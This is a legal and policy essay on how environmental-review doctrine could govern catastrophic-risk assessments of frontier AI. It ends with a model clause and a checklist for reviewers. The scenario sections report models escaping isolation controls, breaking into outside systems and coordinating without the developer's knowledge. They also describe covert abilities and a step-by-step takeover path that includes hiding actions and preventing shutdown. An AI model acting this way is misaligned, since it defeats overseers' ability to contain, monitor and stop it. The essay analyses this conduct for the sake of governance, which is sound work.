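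The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none on 29 May 2025. Writing for the majority, Justice Kavanaugh told courts to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of an EIS and on scientific predictions, as long as the final decision is "reasonable and reasonably explained". The majority also held that an agency need not study the effects of a separate project, even a foreseeable one. Three justices reached the same result without relying on deference. They reasoned that the law did not allow the Board to reject the railway over drilling or refining, so the Board did not need to study them further.

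The ruling on separate projects has limits. If an oil train derailed on the new line, the damage would be an effect of the railway itself. The majority also accepted that agencies may have to study effects that happen elsewhere or later, and gave the example of housing built next to a ski resort at the same time. AI developers will probably want to describe their customers' products as separate projects, but the comparison is weak because a developer can change or withhold its model, whereas the Board could not keep oil off the railway.

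Columbia Law School argues for a narrow reading of the whole decision. It reasons that the case did not test the limits of deference, because the majority said the dispute was "not close", and that judges should still step in when an agency has missed something major.

### The first year and a half

Lower courts have mostly read *Seven County* broadly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed dozens of rulings in *One Year After Seven County* (2026) and found that agencies won more than 80 percent of them. Danko, Hernandez and Wagner, in *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, counted 12 federal appeals decided after *Seven County* that year. Agencies won 11 outright and partly won the other, while they had won outright in about half of the year's earlier appeals. According to the American College of Environmental Lawyers, the D.C. Circuit wrote in a pipeline case that "the era of searching NEPA review is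 over", or at least should be. The Ninth Circuit has applied the same deference to the shorter environmental assessments.

Danko and colleagues describe two cases about safety. Early in 2025, before *Seven County*, the D.C. Circuit held that a federal agency had not examined public safety closely enough to justify skipping an EIS for a rule on liquefied natural gas. After *Seven County*, the same court accepted an agency's discussion of a gas pipeline's added safety risks, which relied on federal safety standards and the remote location of a compressor station. The facts were different, so the two cases do not prove that the standard for accidents has fallen. But an agency can now expect a court to accept a fairly short explanation of why existing safeguards are enough.

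Agencies still lose in court if their work is too vague to check. A federal court in Washington State rejected a Forest Service study because its maps and management plan did not allow meaningful public comment. Another court, in Alaska, found that the Forest Service had defined a project's purpose so narrowly that it had effectively decided the outcome in advance.

Two other trends in WilmerHale's review are more worrying for anyone concerned about omitted disasters. Some judges have inferred the limits an agency set on its study, then deferred to those limits even though the agency never explained them. This removes the most useful check, because a written reason is often the only thing a reviewer can test. Courts have also tended to leave a project's approval in force while the agency corrects its study, so opponents may win the case but get the missing scenario studied only after construction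 has begun.

### Agencies that judge their own experiments

Johnson, the legal scholar who studied the Cassini and Brookhaven disputes, wants courts to scrutinize an agency more closely when it runs the dangerous activity itself. He accepts that agencies can regulate other people well. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act when a private company's activity has a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. By contrast, one calculation in the Brookhaven report put the chance of destroying the Earth at no more than 1 in 10,000, and the report described this as "a comfortable margin of error". That description is surprising, even though the figure was an upper limit rather than an estimate and the panel later tightened it to 1 in 100,000.

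Johnson's main explanation is moral hazard, which arises when one person gets the benefit of a decision and others bear much of the risk. He illustrates it with the astronaut Mike Mullane, who stayed on the space shuttle's upper deck during re-entry to enjoy the view. His assigned seat was beside the escape hatch, which he was supposed to open in an emergency. He had some reason to be careful because he was risking his own life, but he was also risking the lives of the rest of the crew.

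Scientists' concern for their careers adds to the pressure. In 1957 Samuel Goudsmit, the head of Brookhaven's physics department, wrote that he would deny use of the laboratory's accelerator to anyone whose temperament might harm "the cooperative spirit", however good a physicist they were. A scientist who worked under that policy would have hesitated to raise a disaster scenario.

During the Manhattan Project, Arthur Compton approved building the world's first artificial nuclear reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football field without telling the university's president. He later explained that the president could only have said no, and that this would have been the wrong answer. Compton may have been right about the physics, but he avoided asking the person most likely to object.

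Johnson thinks judges can review such decisions without redoing the science. They can ask whether the assessors were in a hurry or had something to gain, how new the underlying theory is, and how many steps the argument has. He also points out that courts have acted on unlikely dangers. In 1946 an appeals court stopped a coal company from removing the pillars that held up a mine beneath a railway, although the judges thought the odds might be against a disaster.

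### The case for deference

The usual argument for deference is that agencies understand the science better than judges do. Hammond (2024), in *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, identifies this comparison as the basis of the nuclear waste decision. In 1987, when people injured by radiation from nuclear weapons tests tried to sue the government, the Ninth Circuit likewise called itself "ill-equipped" to evaluate the officials' safety judgments.

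A second argument is that choosing scenarios is a matter of judgment. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on the meaning of unclear statutes. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen* explains that NEPA studies are different because deciding how long and detailed a study should be takes many small judgments about facts and policy, with no single legally correct answer. The same reasoning applies well to scenarios, since two careful assessors could choose different lists.

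Supporters of deference also say that lawsuits delay useful projects. The Federalist Society's *Supreme Court's Unanimous Ruling in Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, an opinion article, predicts that the decision could cut years off construction. Columbia Law School replies with a study that found only about one lawsuit for every 450 NEPA decisions between 2001 and 2013. That figure understates the burden, because most of those decisions were probably routine and the fear of a lawsuit can lengthen an environmental review that nobody challenges. But the low rate suggests that courts are not the main cause of delay.

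Johnson is also too optimistic about judges. He cites research showing that experts and groups have the ordinary biases about unlikely events, some of which are hard to unlearn, and judges presumably have them too. Judges also see only the disasters that somebody sues over, which may not be the ones that most need study.

Johnson is still right that expertise and self-interest are separate. In the nuclear waste case, the NRC was regulating power companies, while Brookhaven was assessing its own machine. A court can reasonably defer to either on how likely a meteor strike or a strangelet is. It should be less willing to defer when an assessor with a stake in the project omits a scenario without explanation, because a judge can recognize that omission without knowing physics.

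### When the assessor is a company

An AI company is in Brookhaven's position but has a stronger financial motive. It has the expertise that justifies some deference, but it answers to shareholders instead of elected officials and may lose customers to a rival if it delays a release. *Baltimore Gas* and *Seven County* therefore give courts little reason to defer to a company's choice of scenarios.

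In practice the company may still have more freedom than an agency, because fewer people can challenge it. An agency publishes its EIS and has traditionally taken comments on a draft, and anyone with standing who thinks it missed something can sue. An AI company may show its full study only to a regulator, or to no one. The AI laws described earlier do not require a public comment period before a model's release. Illinois lawmakers added an amendment clarifying that private citizens cannot sue under the state's new act, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

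The company whose AI agent nobody has tested for longer than three days might leave out of its assessment the scenario in which copies of the agent evade shutdown across several customers. Whether anybody notices the omission depends on where the company operates.

In the European Union, the AI Office receives the company's Model Report, which includes its scenarios. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, an official can easily see whether loss of control is missing, because the Code lists it. It is harder to notice that a company has chosen a mild loss-of-control scenario instead of a serious one, but the official can compare the scenario with those of other companies. The AI Act also lets the AI Office demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. No American state regulator has comparable powers over frontier models.

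In California, outsiders see a summary of what the company assessed, which need not mention scenarios that it considered and dropped. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries about internal use, but SB 53 exempts these, along with incident reports and employees' reports, from public records requests, according to the legislature's digest, published by CalMatters. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which lawmakers reduced from $10 million, according to the California Assembly's analysis. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue.

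Incident reports can reveal an omitted scenario only after something has gone wrong, and California's lawmakers limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a developer must report a loss of control that injures somebody or causes major property damage, as well as a model that deliberately evades safeguards. If a fault leaves a hundred copies running for an hour after staff try to stop them, but nobody is hurt, the company might decide that it has nothing to report, even though the near miss would be excellent evidence that the omitted scenario belonged in the assessment.

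Employees are the most likely to know when a manager has removed a scenario that a colleague proposed. SB 53 protects employees who tell their employer or a regulator about a danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. Lawmakers dropped contractors from the protection, although outside testers often work under contract. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) nevertheless credits the law with giving employees a secure way to report concerns inside the company. An employee who thinks an assessment is too narrow may still hesitate to report it, because it is hard to show that an unstudied scenario is dangerous.

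New York's law is close to California's but has a shorter deadline for incident reports. Illinois adds an annual audit, which large developers must hire an independent third party to conduct from January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The developer then has 30 days to publish a high-level summary of the audit report.

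Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor checks compliance with the act's requirements for safety frameworks. If the company's framework says that staff will study long-running agents and they did not, the auditor should report it, but if the framework never mentions such agents, the company may still pass the audit. The auditor's report must also include recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026), so a conscientious auditor could suggest the missing scenario there.

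| Person | Where | How they might notice the omission | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office official | EU | Compare the Model Report with the Code's list and with rivals' reports | Demand documents, test the model, order changes or withdrawal |
| State official | California, New York, Illinois | Read summaries and incident reports | Ask questions; the attorney general can seek a penalty |
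| Employee | All four | Remember that somebody raised the scenario | Tell the company or a regulator, with some legal protection |
| Auditor | Illinois, from 2028 | Find that the company did not follow its framework | Report the breach and recommend changes |
| Customer or researcher | All four | Compare the public summary with their own tests | Publish the results or tell the regulator |

### Options for a drafter

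A rule for AI can use several kinds of review, and each tends to fail in its own way.

| Kind of review | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Legal fees and delay | Judges defer, or rule after the release |
| Expert panel | Months of scarce specialists' time | Members share the assessor's interests |
| Independent audit | Annual fees and access to secret material | The auditor checks procedure and misses the gap |
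| Public comment | Staff time to read the replies | Form letters, and commenters who know too little |
| Duty to answer dissent | A written reply to each serious objection | Standard phrases, and critics who stay silent |

Court review is best kept for plain failures, such as leaving out a compulsory scenario or excluding another without giving a reason. The law must also say when someone can sue. In October 2026 the Supreme Court heard argument on whether a Guam group can challenge the Air Force's plan to explode old munitions even though the territory's environmental agency has not yet approved it, according to Law360's *Justices Wary Of Prolonging Guam Ammo Disposal Suit*. An AI company can release a model much faster than a court can hear a case, so the law could let a judge order the company to write the missing analysis by a fixed date without first deciding whether to stop the release.

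Expert panels can force improvements, as one did with the Boston laboratory's risk assessment, but the Brookhaven panel shows the danger of letting the assessor choose the members. An AI regulator should choose the panel members itself and include people who understand the technology but have no stake in the product.

An audit would be more useful if the auditor also had to examine the scenarios that the company rejected. The auditor could read the company's written reasons, check a sample of them against the evidence, and list any that the evidence did not support. This would cost more than checking a framework and require an auditor who understands AI as well as procedure. Because the company would be paying the auditor, it might respond to criticism by choosing a more lenient one next time, so the regulator should approve the choice of auditor and limit how many years one firm can serve.

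Public commenters can point out a danger that the experts missed, as the forester did by warning about wildfire at Los Alamos. But most comments may be form letters, as they were when CEQ removed its NEPA rules. An AI company could publish a short list of the scenarios it plans to study and ask only which ones are missing, a question outsiders could answer without seeing confidential test results.

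A duty to answer dissent is the least burdensome option and probably the best place to start. Shortly before *Seven County*, the Ninth Circuit held that an agency had not properly explained how it dealt with scientific uncertainty, and that it had to engage meaningfully with contrary scientific views. AI companies could have the same duty. If an employee, auditor or outside expert proposed a scenario with some evidence behind it, the company would have to study it or explain in writing which step of the scenario it doubted. Critics should be able to submit proposals anonymously, since Goudsmit's policy would have harmed a physicist who voiced worries. The regulator would receive both the proposal and the reply, so the company could not keep an objection internal.

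Fining a company for omitting a scenario it should have studied does not get the scenario studied, and a rich company may simply pay the fine. The regulator should also be able to order the missing analysis and, if the scenario could kill many people, delay the release until the company finishes it.

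## Four AI scenarios put through the tests

Suppose that in December 2026 a frontier developer has just finished training a new model. Its engineers already use the model inside the company, and next month it will sell access through its own servers. Some customers are electricity and water companies that want agents to help run their networks. The developer must decide which of these catastrophes belong in its assessment:

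1. The model helps a person with little training make a biological weapon.
2. The model, while working inside the company, acts outside its permitted limits and causes mass harm.
3. Many agents built on the model fail together in critical infrastructure.
4. AI systems permanently take control from humanity.

The company is imaginary, but it can draw on real evidence from 2025 and 2026. Most of that evidence concerns other companies' models, so the assessor has to consider how closely the new model resembles them.

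### A novice and a biological weapon

In this scenario, someone who wants to kill many people but lacks laboratory skills gets past the model's safeguards, uses the model to help make a dangerous pathogen, and releases it.

The best experiment on the laboratory work ran in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together resembled making a virus. Half could use the internet and leading AI models with some safety filters switched off, while the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

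Only nine people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A company might still quote this result to show that AI does not help novices. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better on 21 of the 22 tracked steps. The models used in the trial are now about a year and a half old.

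The American AI company Anthropic published more recent evidence in its *System Card* (2026), released in September with its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic treats the models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. It calls this judgment conservative because it cannot be sure that the models are that capable. Specialists who tested a version without the usual safeguards rated its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0.

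Anthropic also found that the model made mistakes, including wrong quantities. Users tended to catch these only if they knew enough to challenge the model, which is somewhat reassuring about novices but less so about trained people. Anthropic considers the remaining risk low but not negligible, given its safeguards.

Nobody has published a laboratory trial as large as Hong's with a model from late 2026. The developer doesn't know how many people would seriously attempt such an attack, or how many of them could get past its safeguards.

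### A model that leaves its limits inside the company

In this scenario, the model is doing ordinary work for the developer, such as testing software, when it gets past the barriers meant to contain it. It then reaches outside systems and does serious damage before staff stop it.

The first half of this scenario has happened. In 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had built a message board to work together, apparently without OpenAI's knowledge.

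OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its controls. Then, on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had assumed in its safety argument that the model could not reach the live internet. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that in October OpenAI said it had resumed training and internal use, with internet access barred during frontier training.

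*OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (Condon, 2026) describes milder incidents, in which agents went beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. One group found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The incidents did not appear to expose any nonpublic information.

Newer models may behave better. OpenAI built a test, based partly on the Hugging Face incident, to see whether a model given a very hard task will go beyond its authorised target. An older model did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September, never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. An assessor should also report the number of trials, because after 100 trials with no failures,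 the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. When it monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01 percent of responses, always to finish a user's task. If the model gave 10 million responses a day, that could still mean hundreds of cases each day.

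The evidence does not show a breach leading to mass harm. None of these incidents is known to have injured anybody, and Condon quotes OpenAI's chief executive as calling the Hugging Face break-in the most severe event so far. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* does provide evidence about capability. It says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

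### Many agents with the same fault

Suppose a region's electricity companies all use agents built on the new model. During a heatwave, the agents misread the same unusual pattern of demand and disconnect power stations that should have stayed on. This could happen without any agent having goals of its own, escaping human control or cooperating with another.

Copies of a model share the same weights, so the same unusual input can produce the same mistake in many places. Engineers have long studied a similar problem in identical pumps and valves. The mechanism is easy to test by giving many copies of the model the same difficult case. Jackson and colleagues say that scenarios with AI agents often involve several agents and failures that spread between them, and that leaving out these interactions can make a risk look smaller or larger than it is.

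The Hugging Face incident is limited evidence here because it involved agents cooperating in one company's test, not separate customers' agents making the same mistake. The developer's own error records would be more relevant. The developer also needs to know how many infrastructure customers it has, what their agents can switch off, and whether staff could take over by hand. It can find out much of this by asking those customers.

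### Permanent loss of control

In the broadest scenario, AI systems gain so much power that people permanently lose the ability to direct them or shut them down.

Anthropic describes a plausible beginning in which a model that people rely on heavily, with wide access to sensitive systems and some ability to hide what it is doing, might take actions that irreversibly make a later global catastrophe more likely. Scenario 2 could therefore develop into scenario 4 without many deaths at first.

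Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides the argument that this risk is low into separate claims, including that its models probably don't have strong abilities to act covertly and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment. Anthropic also admits that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Separating the claims is good practice for an assessment because a reader can check each one against later evidence. A month later, for instance, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 had somewhat stronger covert abilities than earlier models, though it did not think this raised the overall risk.

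On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It would be odd for a company that publicly supports such limits to write in an assessment that the danger of a takeover is unforeseeable, although the statement is not evidence that one will happen.

The later steps rest on argument, because nobody has shown how an AI system would overcome governments, armies and rival AI systems, or make its control permanent. Jackson and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios have no historical parallels, which makes it hard to list them or to check estimates against real events.

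### The results compared

The table assumes that the company has signed the EU Code and that SB 53 applies to it. For the worst-case and foreseeability rules, it treats the company as if it were an agency writing an EIS. **Every probability is an assumption made for illustration, not an estimate from the evidence.**

| Scenario | Worst-case rule (1978) | Foreseeability rule (1986) | Cut-off of 1 in a million a year | SB 53 | EU Code |
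|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Biological weapon | Include | Include | Include (assumed 1 in 10,000) | Probably include | Include |
| 2. Internal model causes mass harm | Include | Include | Include (assumed 1 in 100,000) | Include if "material" | Include |
| 3. Agents fail together | Include | Include the shared fault; the damage depends on customer data | Leave out if failures are independent (assumed 1 in 8 million); include if they are linked (assumed 1 in 800) | Usually leave out | Depends on the company's own search |
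| 4. Permanent takeover | Include the early steps; courts differed on the rest | Include the early steps only | No usable estimate | Include only if one incident does enough damage | Include loss of control, but not necessarily a permanent one |

**Biological weapon.** All five tests point towards including this scenario, with some doubt under SB 53. The figure of 1 in 10,000 is based on the assumptions that ten people a year seriously try to use the model for an attack, that 1 percent of them get past the safeguards, and that 1 in 1,000 of those who do causes mass casualties.

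SB 53 covers "expert-level" help with such weapons, so its reach can depend heavily on how that term is read. On Anthropic's scale, the term describes a score of 3, while the biologists' median was 2. A developer with similar results could argue that its model falls just short, but the argument is weak because two chemists gave higher ratings and the statute does not use Anthropic's scale.

If experts disagreed about whether the model could help a novice, CEQ's worst-case rule would require the company to assume that it could, while the 1986 rule would let the company adopt the more reassuring view. The company would still have to explain why a trial of mid-2025 models was a good guide to a model from December 2026.

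**Internal model.** Under SB 53, the developer could decide that the risk is not material because no known incident has caused mass harm. The Code also applies, because the developer plans to sell the model, and it offers no similar way to dismiss the risk.

The cut-off result is much less secure than it looks because it depends on an assumed probability. The figure is based on one serious breach a year and a 1 in 100,000 chance that a breach causes mass harm. If the company assumed a 1 in 2 million chance instead, it could leave the scenario out, and a handful of breaches without casualties would not be enough to prove that assumption wrong.

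The two CEQ rules give the same result on inclusion but differ on what the company may assume about its safeguards. Under the worst-case rule, it could not simply assume that its barriers would hold when similar ones had failed, while the 1986 rule would let it decide, after reviewing the evidence, that improved barriers were good enough.

**Agents failing together.** The results differ most for this scenario. The worst-case rule would cover it because important information is missing and the company has facts from which to project. But the company would first have to obtain essential information if the cost were reasonable, and a survey of its infrastructure customers would be cheap.

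Both CEQ rules contained that duty. Under the 1986 rule, accepted engineering methods and repeatable tests would support the claim that the shared fault exists. The survey results would then determine how far the company had to analyse the damage. If only two small water companies used the agents, there might be little evidence for mass harm. If most of a region's electricity companies used them, the company could hardly justify analysing only the fault.

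The cut-off produces opposite answers depending on whether failures are independent. Suppose that a deadly blackout requires the agents at three electricity companies to fail during the same summer peak, and that each company has a 1 in 200 chance of such a failure in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 1 in 8 million. Now suppose that a failure at one company has a one-in-two chance of spreading to the second, and then a one-in-two chance of spreading from there to the third. The chance that all three fail is then 1 in 800. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models treat their numbers as independent, and that this is rarely justified.

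SB 53 would usually not cover the blackout, even if it killed 500 people, because an agent that disconnects a power station by mistake has not helped to make a weapon, done what would be a serious crime for a human, or evaded anyone's control. This is probably the most important gap in the table, since ordinary mistakes are at least as easy to imagine as escapes.

The Code's open search mentions major accidents and damage to critical infrastructure, so a careful company should find this scenario. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The better view is that it is, since customers give agents this much responsibility only because the models are so capable. A company could still argue that a weaker model would make the same mistake.

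**Permanent takeover.** Under both the Galveston reading and the 1986 rule, the company could stop its analysis at the last step supported by evidence. Under the Ninth Circuit's broadest language, it might have to analyse the whole scenario. Nobody can estimate the full scenario's probability with enough confidence to apply the cut-off of 1 in a million a year.

Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if a single incident does enough damage. A gradual takeover without one would fall outside the definition, although many people would consider it worse than a single deadly attack. The Code requires a loss-of-control scenario, but a company could meet that requirement by describing an agent that ignores shutdown commands for an hour, without ever considering a lasting loss of control.

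### Breaking a takeover into steps

A company that assesses "permanent takeover" as a single event will probably call it too speculative, but it will reach a different conclusion if it examines each step separately.

| Step | Best evidence in late 2026 | Treatment under the 1986 rule |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts outside its limits | Incidents at OpenAI | Include |
| It hides its actions from staff | Tests show some ability to complete covert tasks; Anthropic's monitoring found no long-term strategic deception | Include the ability, and say that nobody has seen sustained use of it |
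| It gains access to outside systems | The Hugging Face incident | Include |
| It prevents people from stopping it | Little direct evidence; OpenAI was able to stop its training runs | Include a short analysis and state the gap |
| It overcomes governments and other institutions | Argument only | Leave out |
| Nobody can ever reverse the result | Argument only | Leave out |

The first three steps are close to scenario 2, so a company that has analysed that scenario has already done much of the analysis for them. It can't skip the first three steps because the last two are weak. A critic can't cite the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that an AI system could defeat an army.

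The table also shows where a new safeguard or experiment would help. The fourth step is the first with little direct evidence, and a company can test it safely in an isolated system by trying to stop a model that has a reason to continue. Because the 1986 wording is circular, a company could omit the last two rows without admitting that anything was missing.

An assessor who multiplies the steps' probabilities as if they were independent can greatly underestimate the risk. Suppose each of the six steps has a 1 in 10 chance. If they were independent, the chance of a takeover would be 1 in a million. But a model that is good enough to complete the early steps will probably be better than average at the later ones. If the first step has a 1 in 10 chance and each later step has an even chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the chance of a takeover is 1 in 320. These numbers are again only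 illustrations, but the gap between the two results is a good reason to use the steps to organise evidence before calculating anything from them.

### The same scenarios in 2022

A company writing in 2022 would have had much less to report. It could have cited that year's survey of researchers and many arguments about how a model might behave, but no trial like Hong's and no incident like the one at Hugging Face. Few companies then would have given an AI agent access to a power station.

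Under the 1986 rule, the company could probably have left out scenarios 2 and 4. It might have discussed scenario 1 briefly, as a possibility that needed testing. Engineers already understood shared faults, but scenario 3 would have lacked the agents. The worst-case rule would have produced similar results on the Galveston reading, which required a base of information. On the Ninth Circuit's broader reading, the company might have had to analyse all four.

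If the Code's list had existed in 2022, the company would have had to study scenarios 1, 2 and 4 then, as it does now. Companies would have had to look for evidence before the first serious incident. That is a considerable advantage, but it depends on the drafters guessing correctly, and in 2022 they might just as easily have listed the wrong dangers.

Assessments of biological weapons risk can go out of date quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI expected some of its next models to reach its high-risk level for helping people create biological weapons, according to Fortune (2025). That summer's laboratory trial found no significant effect on novices. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating its models as able to give such help to people with basic training. A company that relied on any one of these findings or judgments without giving its date would mislead its readers.

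### A model clause

The following clause is meant to close the gaps in the table. It takes the figures of 50 people and $1 billion from SB 53 but omits that law's requirement that the harm result from a single incident. The 30-day deadline is only a suggestion.

1. A developer must assess catastrophic risks before it trains a frontier model with tools, uses the model internally, sells access to it or publishes its weights.
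2. The assessment must cover mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control (including one that people cannot reverse) and the simultaneous failure of many copies. It must also cover any other scenario that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, if credible evidence supports the model's part in it.
3. The developer must divide each scenario into steps and give the evidence for each, with its date and conditions. Credible evidence means an investigated incident, an experiment that an independent team could repeat, or a theoretical argument whose assumptions others can check.
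4. If credible evidence supports a step, or qualified experts reasonably disagree about it, the developer must analyse what would happen if the main safeguard failed. Where the evidence ends, the developer may stop, but it must name the gap and say how somebody could fill it.
5. A low probability may shorten the analysis of a scenario but may not remove the scenario.
6. If an incident or test contradicts an assumption in the assessment, the developer must revise the assessment within 30 days.

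Developers may object to an assessment before training because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. The first version could be short and focus on containment, since the September incident happened during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further in one respect and says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI admits that such documents are not yet as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

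The second paragraph of the clause is broad, but the words "the model's part in it" exclude some conjecture. A critic who wanted to add an asteroid strike to the assessment would need evidence that the model could help cause the strike or make its effects worse.

### A checklist for reviewers

1. **Does the assessment cover ordinary mistakes?** Scenario 3 usually falls outside SB 53 because the agents commit no crime and evade nobody's control. Look for at least one disaster in which every agent is trying to do its job.
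2. **Did the company ask its customers?** The foreseeability result for scenario 3 depends on how many infrastructure companies use the agents. If the company says that it doesn't know, ask what it would cost to find out.
3. **Would a linked failure change the answer?** The cut-off gave 1 in 8 million or 1 in 800 for the same blackout. Ask for the calculation without the assumption of independence.
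4. **Could the evidence rule out a higher probability?** The cut-off result for scenario 2 depended on a guess about how often a breach leads to mass harm. The company should show the whole plausible range.
5. **What does the company mean by "expert-level", "material" and "catastrophic"?** The first two words could decide whether SB 53 covers scenarios 1 and 2. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently, so check which definition each conclusion uses.
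6. **How old is the evidence, and which model does it concern?** Under the foreseeability rule, a company could use the 2025 trial to support a reassuring view of scenario 1. It should explain why the result still applies.
7. **Does the assessment cover work before release?** The Code applies to scenario 2 here only because the company plans to sell the model. Look for scenarios during training and internal use.
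8. **Does it assume that a safeguard will work after a similar one has failed?** The worst-case rule would not allow this in scenario 2. Compare the assumptions with the company's incident reports and those of its rivals.
9. **Does any loss-of-control scenario last?** The Code would let a company answer scenario 4 with an agent that ignores shutdown for an hour. At least one scenario should consider what happens if staff cannot regain control.
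10. **Does the company say where its evidence ends?** The foreseeability rule would let it drop the last steps of scenario 4 without comment. The assessment should name those steps even if it does not analyse them.
11. **Has anybody independent checked the unsupported judgments?** No outsider could test the assumed figure for scenario 2 from public incidents alone. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes outside researchers working inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Ask whether such assessors saw the scenarios that the company rejected as well as the ones it kept.
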